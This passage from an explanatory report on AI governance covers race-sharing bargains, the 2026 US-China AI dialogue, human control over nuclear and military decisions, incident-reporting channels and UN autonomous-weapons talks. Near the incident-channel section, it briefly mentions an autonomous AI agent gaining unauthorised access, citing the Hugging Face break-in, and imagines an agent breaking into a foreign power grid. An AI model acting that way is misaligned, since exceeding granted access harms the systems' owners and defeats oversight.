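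Stafford and Trager also found that the bargain can work even if either side's monitoring is imperfect. They note that a leader can probably hide a discovery only by not selling products based on it, which makes hiding expensive. They suggest sharing either all research up to a certain date or particular milestones on a schedule.

Sharing is risky because the race might resume after the leader has given up some of its lead. In the 2013 model, a lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.5 means a 60% risk of disaster. If sharing halves the lead and the race then resumes, the risk rises to 80%. If the bargain holds, the leader faces no competition and can be completely safe. The bargain reduces the total risk only if it has more than a 25% chance of holding. That threshold is modest, but the model leaves out the advantage a hostile state might gain by using the shared technology in other areas.

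The nuclear precedent is encouraging but imperfect. Stafford and Trager cite estimates that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Protection by nuclear-armed allies also contributed to this restraint, and some researchers think that help with civilian nuclear programmes spread weapons technology. The prospects for AI are also worse because China has declared that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and won't readily accept permanent second place, while Trump has made it clear that he doesn't want to share America's lead.

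Agreed limits would directly reduce the pressure on developers to drop safeguards, and would keep careful developers from falling behind. They wouldn't make existing systems harder to hack, and states using the AI they already had could still go to war by mistake.

### The talks of 2026

AI companies have proposed limits of their own. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

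Evaluators embedded in companies could see what satellites can't, such as whether a company skipped a test, but they can report only on companies that let them in. Competitors who agree to slow down might also break competition law. Governments could authorise such agreements, but this wouldn't bind foreign companies.

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in the same month, during trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the end of September, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would be by November, and China's State Council said it would be in November, according to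 ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Bessent said in early November that he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing these methods is a sensible place to start because each country has an interest in preventing an accident in the other, and can describe a safety test without giving away how to build the model.

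Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced afterwards that they would create "joint guardrails". He didn't say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It's unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate session. Even so, the announcement was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win.

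Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use the country's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a wider AI safety pact in time for a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report, says that few people know what form the pact will take and that it would need American and Chinese approval.

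### Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons

Governments that can't agree to limit AI in general may still agree to keep it out of a few decisions. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. Such a rule guards against the worst version of the border example, a nuclear launch in response to a false alarm.

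Neither state can inspect the other's launch system, so each must take the other's word. But each has reason to keep the promise, because no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war without permission. The rule also has few drawbacks, since leaders would make this decision very rarely, and a launch order that takes a few minutes longer is usually better than a mistaken one.

A state might still be tempted to automate retaliation if it fears that a surprise attack would kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation, but by most accounts the system left the final launch decision to officers in a bunker. A government could reduce the temptation by better protecting its leaders and their communications, which it can do without anyone else's agreement.

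### A wider rule for military AI

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen and agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but VOA reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, said only that Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

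The meaning of "involved" matters a great deal. A general might approve an entire campaign and leave each strike to the machines, or an officer might have to approve every target. Even the stricter version can become a formality. An officer who has to approve 600 targets in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

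Outsiders can't see how carefully an army's officers review targets, so a rival can't verify this rule as it might verify a limit on chips. Supporters could reply that an unverified rule still affects training, procurement and military law, and gives officers grounds to object to a system that ignores it. This is plausible for armies that already take such rules seriously, but less so in a long war where one side believes the other has stopped following the rule.

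The planned incident channel could help when something goes wrong despite the rules. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a foreign power grid, the government of the country it came from could explain this before the other side prepared to retaliate. Technology analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by VOA, says both countries would first have to require companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely trigger, which has already happened between companies in the Hugging Face break-in.

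A false alarm that unfolds over hours leaves time for a call, but if two automated systems exchange fire within seconds, the fighting could be serious before anyone picks up the phone. The channel therefore works best with a rule that makes the systems wait for a human. The other government also has to believe the caller, since a government that attacked on purpose might claim it was an accident.

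### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a new measure. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

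On 21 November 2026, a review conference in Geneva agreed on a compromise on autonomous weapons that gives government experts two years to draw up an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

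Such a ban would be difficult to verify because autonomy depends largely on software. An update could remove the need for a pilot to approve a drone's strikes without changing how the drone looks. Inspectors might learn more from stored records of who approved each strike, but armies would be reluctant to share these during a war.

A treaty can change what other countries do even if the strongest military powers reject it. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines although the US, Russia and China stayed out, and the legal trade in these mines almost disappeared. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. Countries may similarly give up autonomous weapons while they feel safe and want them back when a war seems likely.

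Rules on particular uses of AI mainly address conflicts that break out even though every safeguard works. They can also give developers a reason to keep human approval, a safeguard that a military customer might otherwise remove. They don't slow the race to build more capable AI or stop an opponent from feeding false reports to the person who gives approval.
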